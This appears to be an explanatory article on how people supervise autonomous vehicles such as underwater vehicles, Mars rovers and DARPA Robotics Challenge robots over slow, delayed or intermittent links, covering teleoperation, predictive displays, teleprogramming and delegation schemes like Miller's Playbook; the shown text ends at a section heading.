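# Human supervision of autonomous vehicles over severely limited communications

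## The operator, the vehicle and the link

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot submarine that works without a cable to its ship. Survey teams use AUVs to map the seabed. Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues report in *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey* that a modern AUV can map a few tens of square kilometres at a resolution of about a metre in a dive of about 24 hours. It typically follows a route that the operator loaded before launch, and the crew gets the map only after lifting the vehicle out of the water. During the dive, the operator on the ship sees almost none of the survey data. The operator's screen updates only when the vehicle's acoustic modem, which turns data into sound, sends an occasional short burst with the vehicle's position, depth, battery charge and perhaps a fault code.

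Operators of other autonomous vehicles can be in much the same position. Rovers on Mars, robots in tunnels and drones under radio jamming exchange only a few messages with their operators, and some of those messages arrive late or never. The operators have to make many decisions before the vehicle leaves and then infer its state from limited information, and the link determines how much of each they have to do.

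### Throughput, latency and availability

A link can be poor in several largely independent ways. Throughput, often called bandwidth, is the number of bits the link delivers per second. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. Availability is the share of time the link works at all. A contact window is a period when the operator and vehicle can exchange messages.

Under water all three are bad, because sea water absorbs radio waves. A Wi-Fi signal fades out within about 10 centimetres, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*, an introduction for seabed surveyors. Sound carries much further, but it travels at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than light in air. The high frequencies that could carry more data fade fastest, so systems that reach tens of kilometres can use only a narrow band of low frequencies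 and typically deliver a few hundred bits per second.

The time a message needs has two main parts. The modem must push out all the bits, and the sound must then cover the distance:

delivery time = (message length ÷ throughput) + (distance ÷ speed of sound)

*An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Huangfu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum in its network model and adds a small term for the preamble, a signal that precedes the data.

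If an AUV is 15 kilometres from its ship and its modem delivers 300 bits per second, a picture of 1 million bits takes 3,333 seconds (about 56 minutes) to send, and a status message of 256 bits takes 0.85 seconds. Both also need 10 seconds to cross the water, so the complete status message reaches the ship after about 11 seconds. A modem ten times faster would cut the picture's delivery time to under six minutes, but the status message would still take about 10 seconds because nearly all of its delay is travel time.

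Low throughput restricts both what the operator can see and what commands the operator can send. An acoustic link can carry status reports, positions and short descriptions of what the sonar has detected, but it cannot carry sonar images as fast as the vehicle collects them. An operator who can wait an hour can still receive an image. In *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, Schneider and Schmidt name throughput as the main difficulty in commanding vehicles at sea, and they compress orders and status reports into very short messages to deal with it.

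An operator cannot reduce latency by waiting. Suppose the AUV in the example moves at 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace. Its report takes 11 seconds to arrive and a short command takes another 11 to go back, so the vehicle moves 33 metres before any correction reaches it, even if the operator decides instantly. That distance hardly matters on a survey line several kilometres long, but the correction would arrive too late to avoid a rock 20 metres ahead.

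The operator can take part only when the link is available. If the same link works for only ten minutes in every hour, each contact window carries 180,000 bits, and the picture is complete in the sixth window, more than five hours after the first opened. The gaps between windows are a bigger problem than the lower average data rate, because a vehicle that needs advice two minutes after a window closes must wait 48 minutes for it or manage alone.

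### What links deliver in practice

Recent field work with acoustic modems supports the low figures. *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026), a paper on how modems share a channel, reports 100 bits per second for its own equipment, which also needs around 5 seconds between transmissions. Lindzey and colleagues report that a rough, 3,632-byte version of a seabed photograph took about 40 seconds to send, or about 730 bits per second. A survey, *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), is less consistent. Its text gives tens to hundreds of bits per second for low-frequency modems that reach tens of kilometres or more, but one of its tables gives about 10,000 bits per second for distances of 5 to 100 kilometres. The equipment used at sea is closer to the lower figure, and 300 bits per second is a reasonable working value.

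Availability is harder to quantify under water. Sound bends as temperature and salinity change with depth, which leaves shadow zones it does not reach, and clouds of bubbles near the surface also block it. Echoes from the seabed and the surface blur the signal that does arrive. A vehicle can sometimes improve its chances of communicating. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025 in which the leading AUV measured the water around it to work out the best depth for communication. The operator followed the exchange from a laboratory on the support ship, through a Wi-Fi connection to a surface buoy with a modem. The last stretch, which was acoustic, set the limits for the whole link.

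The link from Mars is nearly the opposite, with a fast first hop but a long delay. The rover Perseverance can send up to 2 million bits per second to a spacecraft orbiting overhead, according to *Perseverance Rover Mission Support* (2021), a data sheet from L3Harris, which made the radio. At that rate, the million-bit picture would take half a second to send to the orbiter. But Mars is on average more than 140 million miles away (L3Harris, 2026), and radio signals take about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. General Dynamics Mission Systems (2021), which built another of the rover's radios, gives a range of 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move.

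Contact with the rover is also limited to scheduled times. The orbiters collect its data only when they pass over. In the other direction, NASA can send commands only in reserved time on one of the large antennas of its Deep Space Network, which must be pointing at Mars when Perseverance wakes up and turns its own antenna towards Earth. Sometimes Mars blocks the signal. Before the rover landed, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) expected the horizon to mostly block the direct signal to Earth for the last two minutes of the descent. Even when a direct path exists during a landing, it carries very little information. JPL describes simple tones that convey basic health and status.

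For radio under jamming, public figures are older and less direct. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) lists the rates of American military links built to resist jamming. The slowest service of one satellite system ran at 2,400 bits per second, and a common data link for drones carried commands to aircraft up to 200 kilometres away at 200,000 bits per second. These are nominal rates for twenty-year-old equipment, which the report did not measure under enemy jamming, but they give a sense of scale. According to the same report, a drone's ordinary command traffic runs at a few hundred thousand bits per second, roughly a hundred times what the slow satellite service could carry.

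| Link | Throughput | One-way travel time | Sending time for 1 million bits | What interrupts contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range acoustic | 100 to a few hundred bit/s | 10 s per 15 km | 2 h 47 min at 100 bit/s, 56 min at 300 bit/s | Shadow zones, bubbles, echoes |
| Jam-resistant satellite radio, slowest service (2005) | 2,400 bit/s | A fraction of a second | About 7 min | Jamming stronger than the design allows for |
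| Jam-resistant drone uplink (2005) | 200,000 bit/s | Under a millisecond | 5 s | Jamming, loss of line of sight |
| Mars rover by way of an orbiter | Up to 2,000,000 bit/s on the first hop | 3 to 22 min to Earth | 0.5 s on the first hop | Orbiter out of view, antenna time on Earth |

Tunnels do not fit into such a table because a typical data rate would mean little there. Radio is as fast in a tunnel as anywhere else while the vehicle and transmitter are in sight of each other, but the signal may be gone a few bends further on. The main limitation for the operator of a tunnel robot is therefore the link's availability.

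Two links with the same availability can also place quite different demands on operators, depending on whether the gaps are predictable. Mission controllers know when the next orbiter will pass over a rover and can prepare for it. An AUV loses contact without warning when it drifts into a shadow zone, and an opponent with a jammer will deliberately jam the link at the worst moment.

### Ways of dividing the work

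In teleoperation, a person continuously steers a distant vehicle using what its sensors show. Underwater teleoperation uses a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which trails a cable that carries power and data. The Canadian defence study *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011) describes how demanding this is. The pilot constantly corrects for currents, controls the vehicle's movement and rotation in six degrees of freedom, and keeps the cable slack enough for the vehicle to move but tight enough not to tangle.

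In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits and checks progress while the vehicle controls its own movement. Ho and colleagues distinguish AUVs from ROVs on this basis. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for automated road vehicles, separating remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle drives itself and requests advice when it meets something it cannot handle. At the time, German law allowed only remote assistance on public roads and required that no vehicle depend on a quick answer.

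Teleoperation needs a stream of images in one direction, a stream of small corrections in the other and very little delay in either. An acoustic link provides none of these. Hydro International argues that the delay alone would rule out steering an AUV by hand, however much data the link could carry, as it does for a rover on Mars. Links on land can also be inadequate for teleoperation, and the organisers of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American contest for disaster-response robots, deliberately degraded theirs to see how teams would cope.

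The operator therefore delegates, which means giving the vehicle a task together with the limits and conditions under which it may carry it out. "Map this area" is only the task. A usable delegation for an AUV might also tell it to stay 30 metres above the seabed, keep out of a fishing ground to the east, and surface when its battery falls to 10 percent. If the operator leaves something out, the software's default behaviour applies, whether or not anybody thought about it.

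Some decisions can be left open until they arise. For example, the AUV's sonar might pick up an object of about the right size halfway through the survey, when a closer look would use 20 minutes of battery. The vehicle proposes the detour and waits for the operator's approval under management by consent, while under management by exception it announces the detour and makes it unless the operator forbids it. The two feel rather similar on a good link. At 15 kilometres, a proposal and its answer take 22 seconds plus the operator's thinking time, which is tolerable. But if the vehicle is in contact for only ten minutes in the hour, management by consent can leave it circling for 50 minutes while it waits for a decision about 20 minutes of battery, and under management by exception the operator's veto may never arrive.

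The arrangement also affects the operator's workload. Schrank and colleagues, following earlier research, define workload as the difference a person experiences between the information processing a task demands and what they can supply. A poor link can cause both boredom from too little workload and stress from too much in the same shift. The operator may wait through a long quiet stretch, then have to read an hour's worth of reports and answer every open question before the contact window closes.

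### What the operator can know

None of these arrangements works well if the operator misjudges the vehicle's situation. Researchers use the term situation awareness for perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with technical systems, published this division into three levels in 1995. Schrank and colleagues apply it to road vehicles and stress that each level depends on the one below.

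A single status message from the AUV can illustrate the three levels. It puts the vehicle at the start of line 9 of a 12-line survey, at the planned depth, with 35 percent of its battery left. At the first level, perception, the operator takes in those figures. At the second, comprehension, the operator compares them with the plan, which called for 45 percent at this point, and concludes that the vehicle is using more energy than it should. At the third, prediction, the operator works out that the first eight lines used 65 percent of the battery, about 8 percent each, so the AUV will reach its 10 percent reserve partway along the last line and surface with the survey unfinished.

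The link got in the way at the second level. The message shows that the vehicle is using more energy than planned, but not why. If a current is to blame, turning the remaining survey lines to run along it might save the survey, whereas a propeller fouled by fishing line will only get worse. The motor's power readings over the last hour would probably settle the question, but the operator does not have them. Sending them would take up throughput, requesting them would require a message each way through the water, and the link may be down anyway.

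In practice operators have often had less than this. Ho and colleagues wrote that operators commonly did not know an AUV's position or health, and that any telemetry (the measurements and status reports a vehicle sends) typically arrived tens of seconds late and with errors. As a result, operators tended not to trust an AUV to complete its mission. Ho and colleagues drew on published literature rather than tests, and found only two articles directly about the people who operate underwater vehicles. Their study also dates from 2011, and onboard software has improved since then, but the speed of sound still limits how quickly messages can arrive.

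### The central difficulty

The less the operator can see and say over the link, the more decisions people must make in advance or leave to the vehicle. Better modems and compression let the operator decide somewhat more during the mission, but people must still plan the rest or leave it to the vehicle.

People who accept this still disagree about whether AUVs should adapt in the middle of a mission. Hydro International reports that opponents of autonomy cite the delay as a reason to keep the vehicle to one plan, since nobody can supervise a change. A fixed plan tells the crew where to look for the vehicle, but it also means the vehicle will pass the thing it was sent to find and carry on to the end of the line. Hydro International itself concludes that if the data cannot reach a person in time, the vehicle must interpret them and act on them, perhaps with a human supervisor who holds a veto.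 The software for this is demanding, and Lindzey and colleagues explain that progress has been slow because the deep sea is an expensive place to test new algorithms and simulations do not yet capture enough of it.

Their own work tries to keep people involved in decisions by using the link capacity left over after the vehicle's status messages. On a cruise in 2022 they searched for sunken cars with a vehicle called NUI. It first mapped the area by sonar from 30 metres above the bottom, while the ship stayed about one and a half water depths away from the site. The acoustic link performed badly at that angle, and the map that arrived during the survey was too poor to show where to look. NUI then had to move closer to the ship, where sound travelled almost straight up, to send the rest of the map data. The finished map had a resolution of one metre, and the operators used it to identify the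 likely positions of two cars. They sent NUI back over one of them with its camera, requested individual pictures from the time it should have passed the spot, and found the car.

NUI also trailed a hair-thin optical fibre, which pilots used to steer the vehicle during part of the dive, so the dive did not test acoustic communication alone. However, the maps and pictures that the team presents were all sent acoustically. Carrying the data back towards the ship took time, but far less than recovering, servicing and relaunching the vehicle would have. A person could still choose the next step mid-dive, but only after the vehicle had interrupted its work to come within communication range.

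## Why direct remote control fails on a poor link

Steering a vehicle remotely by hand is a feedback loop. The link carries a picture from the vehicle's camera to the operator, who moves a joystick to correct the course. The link carries the command back, the vehicle turns, and a later picture shows whether it turned far enough. On a good link, such as the optical fibre NUI's pilots used, this takes a fraction of a second, so the operator can correct small errors before they grow.

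### Where the loop breaks

Suppose a tracked robot drives at 1.5 metres per second. Its pictures take one second to reach the operator, who needs half a second to react, and the command takes another second to go back. The robot covers 3.75 metres between photographing an obstacle and starting to respond to it. If the link can carry only one picture every two seconds, an obstacle that comes into view just after one picture won't appear until the next, and the distance can grow to 6.75 metres. A ten-second dropout can add another 15 metres. The operator also finds it harder to judge speed, because the view jumps from one picture to the next.

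Delay also makes people overcorrect. The robot drifts left, the operator steers right, and the picture doesn't change, so the operator steers further right. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the robot has received too many and is swinging across its course. The operator then makes the same mistake in the other direction.

Control engineers describe the simplest case with two numbers. K is the rate at which the operator corrects, as a share of the visible error per second, and T is the total delay in seconds before a correction takes effect. The swings die out only if:

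K × T < π/2 (about 1.57)

With the AUV's 22-second round trip, the operator can correct at most about 7 percent of the visible error per second before the swings start to grow, and must stay below 2 percent to avoid swinging at all. People don't steer as regularly as this model assumes, and a real vehicle's momentum makes the problem worse, but the model shows why even a skilled operator can't overcome the delay by trying harder. The longer the delay, the more gently the operator has to steer, and they may not have time to steer that gently around an obstacle or against a current.

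### Move and wait

People who operate a delayed robot arm usually avoid instability by making a short movement, waiting until the screen shows the result, and then making the next one. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay affected the time needed to complete a simple task. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously, and that he could accurately predict their completion times from data collected without any delay.

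Ferrell's robot arm could only grasp and move in two directions. Black's 1970 thesis, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, which Sheridan supervised, repeated the work with an arm that copied the full range of the operator's arm and hand movements. Black recorded the camera's picture on one video recorder and played the same tape back on a second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late.

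Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and the students completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three used move and wait, although nobody had suggested it to them. They made large, careless movements when they carried an object across the table and many small ones when they lined it up. The delay therefore took up the most time in the parts of the task that needed the most precision. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

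completion time ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A ten-second job with six waits would take 31 seconds at Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, nearly two and a half minutes at the AUV's delay of 22 seconds, and about two and a half hours on Mars at its average distance. The last two figures extend the formula far beyond the delays of a few seconds in the experiments, but they give an idea of how quickly waiting comes to take up most of the job.

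Black's students also had trouble keeping the control arm still during each 3.5-second wait, and even their breathing could move it enough to spoil a careful alignment. They sometimes pressed the robot's jaws into the table without realising it, because Black had turned off the system that let them feel resistance. They could lose several cycles of moving and waiting before they noticed.

The strategy also depends on the surroundings staying still during the wait. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, people tracing a path began to move and pause when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When a set pace prevented pausing, accuracy fell substantially and some people could not finish within the 90-second limit.

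A wheeled robot can usually stop and wait, but this greatly reduces its average speed. If it drives one metre at one metre per second and then waits 3.5 seconds, it averages only 0.22 metres per second. An underwater vehicle may be unable to stop and wait. A modest current of 0.2 metres per second would carry an AUV 4.4 metres during a 22-second wait unless its own software held it in position, and many survey AUVs must keep moving for their fins to steer them.

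### Pointing instead of steering

The vehicle can avoid the delay by running the fast part of the control loop itself. *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving* (Witus, Ellis et al., 2010) compared teleoperation with "point-and-go" control for military ground vehicles. Under point-and-go, the operator marks a spot on the driving camera's image, and the vehicle calculates the forward speed and turning rate needed to reach it.

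The experiment varied both the quality of the link and the roughness of the ground. It included three versions of point-and-go. One used visual dead reckoning, in which a vehicle estimates from its camera pictures how far it has moved towards the goal. The other two used visual servoing, in which it steers by tracking the goal in the picture. Varying the ground made sense because bumps that tilt the camera can make the goal harder for the software to follow and the vehicle harder for a person to drive. Witus and colleagues presented their results as preliminary, so the experiment is weak evidence for how much point-and-go helps at any particular level of degradation.

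Point-and-go commands require very little data. A 640-by-480-pixel picture has about 307,000 points, and 19 bits can identify any one of them. Even the slowest acoustic modem could send that in a fifth of a second. But the operator still needs a picture to point at, which could take an acoustic modem almost an hour to send. Point-and-go therefore makes delay and dropouts much easier to tolerate, but helps less with low throughput.

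Giving a vehicle a series of such points is called waypoint navigation. Some of the early work on it came from NASA's Mars rover programme, according to *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (2020). While the vehicle drives to the next point, the operator can look around with its cameras, but can also become bored, or distrust the vehicle and perform worse as a result. Longer missions need fuller instructions, which fall under methods of delegation.

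### Displays that keep the operator in the loop

Other remedies leave the steering to the operator and are meant to make the delay less harmful. A predictive display calculates where the vehicle will be once it has carried out the commands the operator has already sent. The operator steers this predicted vehicle, which responds immediately.

Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, built two such displays for a PackBot, a small tracked robot that the American military was then using in the field. One drew symbols over the delayed picture to show the effect of commands still on their way. The other warped the picture to resemble the view from the robot's predicted position. They also gave the robot point-and-go control and demonstrated all three methods, showing that they could run on a robot already in service.

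A predictive display can remove much of the overcorrection, because the operator no longer has to remember which commands have yet to take effect. But it can predict only what its model covers. If the tracks slip on gravel, the display shows a turn that the robot isn't making. A person who steps out from behind a wall appears only when the delayed picture arrives.

The operator can also try to stay where the link is good, but the usual signal bars don't show which way to go. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, mounted directional antennas at the four corners of a small robot and compared their signal strengths to find where reception was improving. The interface put a coloured border around the video, green on the side with the stronger signal and red on the weaker side. In earlier trials, the signal rose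 or fell as indicated 78 percent of the time.

Participants then used a robot to search a small indoor maze for symbols. Each had three minutes, and the run ended early if the robot lost its connection. Technical problems ruled out four of the 24 participants, leaving ten with the coloured border and ten with ordinary signal bars.

| Result | Coloured border | Signal bars |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols found, on average | 4.5 | 2.6 |
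| Distance driven | 8.78 m | 5.28 m |
| Time before the run ended | 168 s | 121 s |
| Runs that lost connection | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Collisions per run | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The differences in symbols, distance and time were statistically significant, but the difference in collisions was not. Much of the benefit came from the longer runs. The border group found about 1.6 symbols per minute of driving, and the other group about 1.3. The difference between four and six lost connections is also too small to show much with groups of ten. The display is probably useful at the edge of a radio network, but the operators had live video until the connection failed, and no display can help an operator steer to good reception when the whole work area is out of range.

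### Working on a local model

Teleprogramming goes further and separates the operator's movements from the robot's. The operator works in a computer model of the remote site, which responds without delay. Software translates the operator's actions there into short symbolic commands, such as "move down until you touch the surface". The robot receives these later and carries them out using its own sensors.

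*Teleprogramming for subsea teleoperation using acoustic communication* (Sayers, Paul and colleagues, 1998) describes a test in which an operator in Philadelphia controlled a robot arm on the underwater vehicle JASON, about 500 kilometres away off the coast of Massachusetts. The system combined simulated and real pictures, adjusted to changes in the available throughput and helped the operator recover from errors. The paper's analysis found that underwater acoustic networks could carry the data the system needed. The test used a real arm at sea, but the commands and pictures travelled over the internet and a simulated acoustic link, and JASON is a cabled ROV.

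In teleprogramming, the operator can keep working in the model while the robot catches up, and has to stop only if the robot's actual results differ from the model's. The robot then halts and reports the error, the software resets the model to match the robot's actual state, and the operator starts again from there. Under move and wait, a job with 50 waits of 22 seconds each involves more than 18 minutes of waiting. With teleprogramming, two errors would add 44 seconds of communication delay, plus the time to redo the work. The advantage disappears if the model is wrong often enough.

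Today the local model would probably be a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a specific machine, and often of its surroundings, updated with incoming measurements. Computers can now draw and simulate such a model much better than they could in 1998, but the link still limits how often it can be corrected. Over a long acoustic link, a status message can update the vehicle's position in seconds, while a detailed scan of its surroundings takes far longer. The operator may therefore see the vehicle's nearly current position and badly outdated surroundings displayed with equal sharpness.

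An error in the model does the least harm when the robot can detect it. If the arm should have reached a pipe but touches nothing, the robot can stop and report the problem. Without such a check, the gripper closes beside the pipe and the robot starts the next command as if it were holding the pipe. The operator sees a successful grasp in the model and has no reason to intervene until a real picture arrives.

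### The link at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Teams used several of these methods at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, which brought 23 teams to Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators worked in garages about 400 metres away.

IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* describes the link. IWL supplied the equipment that degraded it, so the company had an interest in presenting the setup as a success, but it also knew how the setup worked. The operators sent their commands over a two-way channel of up to 9,600 bits per second, which stayed open throughout. A second channel carried pictures and three-dimensional scans from the robot at 300 million bits per second. This second channel ran continuously during the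 tasks of driving, getting out of the vehicle, opening the door and climbing the stairs, which represented work outside a building.

The other four tasks represented indoor work, where walls might block the signal. During these tasks, the fast channel opened for only one second at a time between blackouts. The blackouts lasted up to 30 seconds at the start of a run, and the teams did not know when each one would end. They became shorter on average as the run went on and stopped after 45 minutes.

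With 30-second blackouts, the fast channel was available about 3 percent of the time, but a single burst could carry more data than the slow channel could in eight and a half hours. Some teams prepared complete sets of pictures and scans small enough to send in a third of a second, and sent three sets every second so that at least one would fit into the next burst. Others sent small test messages until one got through, then used the slow channel to tell the robot to start sending. These teams had to keep the slow channel almost empty so that the request would reach the robot before the burst ended.

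This link was poor for a humanoid robot but much better than an acoustic modem's. Even its slow channel was 32 times as fast as a long-range acoustic link, which carries 300 bits per second, and radio travel time was negligible. A robot that loses contact completely, as robots did in the tunnels of DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge, needs to do much more by itself.

### How operators and robots shared the work

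DARPA chose Boston Engineering to lead an independent study of how the teams controlled their robots (Boston Engineering, 2022). Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) published the main analysis, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They watched all 23 teams' robots on the course and observed the operators of the 20 teams that agreed to take part in the study.

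Every robot needed help from its operators, but the amount varied. To move an arm, an operator could start a prepared action with one click, drag a virtual hand and let software calculate the arm's movements, or set each joint separately. To make a robot walk, an operator could mark a destination, choose a direction and a number of steps, or place each footstep. On a course of tilted concrete blocks, every observed team adjusted individual footsteps. Software sometimes suggested the initial footsteps, and the robot kept its own balance as it walked.

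The operators usually worked from a display that combined camera images, laser scans and a simulated robot. When the fast channel cut out, the slow one could still carry the robot's joint angles. Some teams used these to draw two robots in the old scan, one where the robot had been when it took the scan and a "ghost" where it was now. An operator could use the ghost to keep working without waiting for the next image.

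The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used a similar method to turn the valve. The operator placed a virtual valve wheel over the one in the scan, and software planned the hand's movements around it. The robot completed the task with very few new pictures. As Boston Engineering notes, this works only if the robot can track its own position accurately from its joint angles.

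Other teams had trouble when the model on the operator's screen did not match the robot's surroundings. Some robots reached for the valve and made the right movements, but with the valve beside the hand instead of in it. These errors occurred mostly while communications were degraded. In another run, a virtual valve wheel stayed on the screen after the robot had moved on to other tasks. The operators knew the course well enough to ignore it, but in an unfamiliar building they might have mistaken it for a real one.

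DARPA had restricted the link partly to encourage autonomy, and the two accounts disagree about whether autonomy improved performance. IWL, watching from the network control room, saw that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and inferred that they were more autonomous. Boston Engineering found little correlation between autonomy and performance. Its evidence is stronger because its researchers could see what the operators were doing. A team might send little data because its robot makes its own decisions, or because its operators work with a good model and need few new pictures.

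Of the interface techniques Norton and colleagues compared, only simulating an action before carrying it out made a statistically significant difference. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The teams chose their own methods, so some of the difference may come from better engineering or more money. The researchers also concluded that balancing the work between operator and robot, and combining sensor data in views the operator could change, improved performance.

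### The link, the robot and the task

The Robot Report notes that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Some of the most visible problems occurred while the link was working well. The driving task had the full video channel, yet Popular Science's *Robots Are Terrible At Driving Cars* reports that the first robots on the course skipped the car and walked slowly down the track.

The robot's build also mattered a great deal. Seven teams had robots that could stand or roll in a stable position without actively balancing, and these teams took four of the top five places. The other sixteen used robots that could fall over if their balance control failed, and a fall brought a ten-minute penalty. Boston Engineering compared the two groups:

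| Measure | Fast channel | Stable robots | Other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door | Continuous | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Time to turn the valve, as a share of the average | Bursts and blackouts | 49.8% | 121.5% |
| Falls per attempt, all movement tasks | Both | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt, all arm and hand tasks | Both | 0% | 6.7% |

The blackouts had not started yet, so they cannot explain the difference at the door. Stability did not guarantee success either, since two of the stable robots scored no points and one of the others completed all eight tasks. Several teams used a humanoid robot called Atlas, and the only one that did not fall belonged to a team that had added cameras at its knees so that the operator could check each footstep.

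The surprise task gives some idea of how much the task itself affected completion time. On the first day, robots had to push down a lever, which took those that succeeded an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds. On the second, they had to move a plug from one socket to another, which took an average of 11 minutes 25 seconds. The blackout arrangement was the same for both tasks, so the extra time mostly reflects the difficulty of handling a plug on a flexible cable. No team ran the whole course both with and without blackouts, so the Finals cannot show how much time the poor link added.

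Preparation also made the link easier to work with. At the 2013 Trials, which Boston Engineering's researchers had also studied, operators spent much of their effort establishing a shared picture of the surroundings with the robot. The teams knew the exact dimensions and positions of the objects in advance, so they could prepare virtual models of them. At a real disaster site, the operators would have had to build many of those models from the robot's scans, received over the same link.

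## Delegating a mission before contact is lost

The teams at the DARPA finals always had a slow channel open to their robots, so an operator could usually correct a bad instruction within seconds. An AUV beyond the range of its ship's modem has no such channel, so its orders must already cover what to do if the current, the battery or the seabed differs from what the operator expected. The operator makes these decisions with less information than the dive would provide, but has hours to think about them rather than a ten-minute contact window.

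### What an operator can hand over

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller models the control of unmanned military vehicles on the way managers and military commanders have long had to direct people they cannot watch. Miller works for Smart Information Flow Technologies, an American company that builds delegation software. He distinguishes five kinds of instruction by what each obliges the subordinate to do. The last column applies them to an AUV about to survey a harbour.

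| Instruction | What the subordinate must do | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring about a stated result by any available means, or report that it can't | Produce a complete map of the harbour floor |
| Plan | Carry out a series of actions whatever the result, or report that it can't | Run these twelve survey lines |
| Prohibition | Avoid certain actions or states | Stay away from the ferry berth |
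| Stipulation | Include certain actions or states in whatever plan it makes | Pass along the fuel pier |
| Policy | Choose between outcomes by the values the supervisor has given them | The berths matter more than the deep channel |

A detailed plan moves the most decisions to the planning stage. The National Research Council describes an extreme case, the American reconnaissance drone Global Hawk. Its planners schedule the route and the places it will photograph, and a single keystroke then starts the aircraft taxiing. The crew of another drone, the Predator, aims the camera by hand during the flight, which requires a far better link than an AUV has.

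When the operator gives the vehicle a goal, the operator decides in advance only what counts as success, and the vehicle's software works out the route as conditions change. This requires much better software. It also requires a better definition of success, one that lets the vehicle measure its progress.

Each prohibition or stipulation fixes one decision for the whole mission. Preferences, which Miller calls policy, guide choices that depend on events. The operator of the harbour survey can't know whether the battery will last, but can decide that the berths take priority if it doesn't. Without that ranking, the AUV would have to query the operator about which part of the map to give up.

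### How much authority goes with the task

Two operators can give the same order and leave very different amounts to the vehicle. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes the difference along three dimensions. One is the breadth of the task. His example is "overfly target", which includes getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and photographing it, and an operator can hand over the whole task or only one leg of the flight. Another is the resources the subordinate may use, such as one aircraft or several. The remaining dimension is authority, which he divides into seven levels. They have quite different consequences when the link is down:

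| Level | What the subordinate may do | While the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | No change |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report | Work continues and the reports wait |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | Work continues, but no veto can arrive |
| Approval | Propose a plan and wait for permission | The vehicle waits |
| Recommend | Suggest actions, leaving the choice to the supervisor | The vehicle waits |
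| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan | Useful only before departure |
| None | Nothing | Nothing happens |

Override corresponds to management by exception, and approval to management by consent. Miller warns that a supervisor may not be able to override in time, and that a late intervention might even destabilise the system. An operator who lets a vehicle act subject to override over an intermittent link should therefore be willing to accept anything it might do between communication windows.

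An operator can also set a different level for each part of a task. An AUV might have full authority over its route around obstacles but need approval before it approaches a suspected mine. Steps that need approval are best placed just before a scheduled contact, when the wait is shortest.

### Building a mission in the Playbook

The Playbook, Miller's best-known design, is named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. When a coach calls a play by name, the players already understand the goal and their parts in it, but they choose their own steps as the play unfolds. Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation to machines needs the same kind of shared understanding. They propose a hierarchical task model, which breaks each large task into smaller ones. The operator gives orders in terms of this model, and the planning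 software uses it to interpret them.

Miller describes a prototype that his group developed with Honeywell Laboratories for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first chooses one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial or suppression of enemy air defences. For airfield denial, the model already contains the flight in, the attack and the flight out. The operator then must mark four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous.

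At this stage the operator can press a button marked "Finish Plan", and the planning software fills in everything else. To control the inbound flight, the operator can instead open that part of the play and choose between flying in formation and dispersing, limit the altitude, pick individual aircraft or place each waypoint. The operator can stop at any level of detail and leave the rest to the software. The shortest order for several aircraft took five selections, one for the play and four for its points.

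The planner also checks whether the order is possible. If the operator has marked a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports that it can't produce a plan, so the operator can change the order before contact is lost. If an AUV set out with the same contradiction in its orders, the problem would become apparent only when its battery ran low and it was out of communication range.

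During the mission, separate event-handling software makes small adjustments and passes commands to the algorithms that fly the aircraft. Miller also wanted the planner to keep checking progress and report when headwinds or equipment failures made success unlikely. On a poor link, that report might arrive too late for the operator to do much about it. The prototypes he describes handled only plans and stipulations. He expected that adding support for prohibitions would need only a small change, and goals a somewhat larger one.

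### Policies for situations nobody can list

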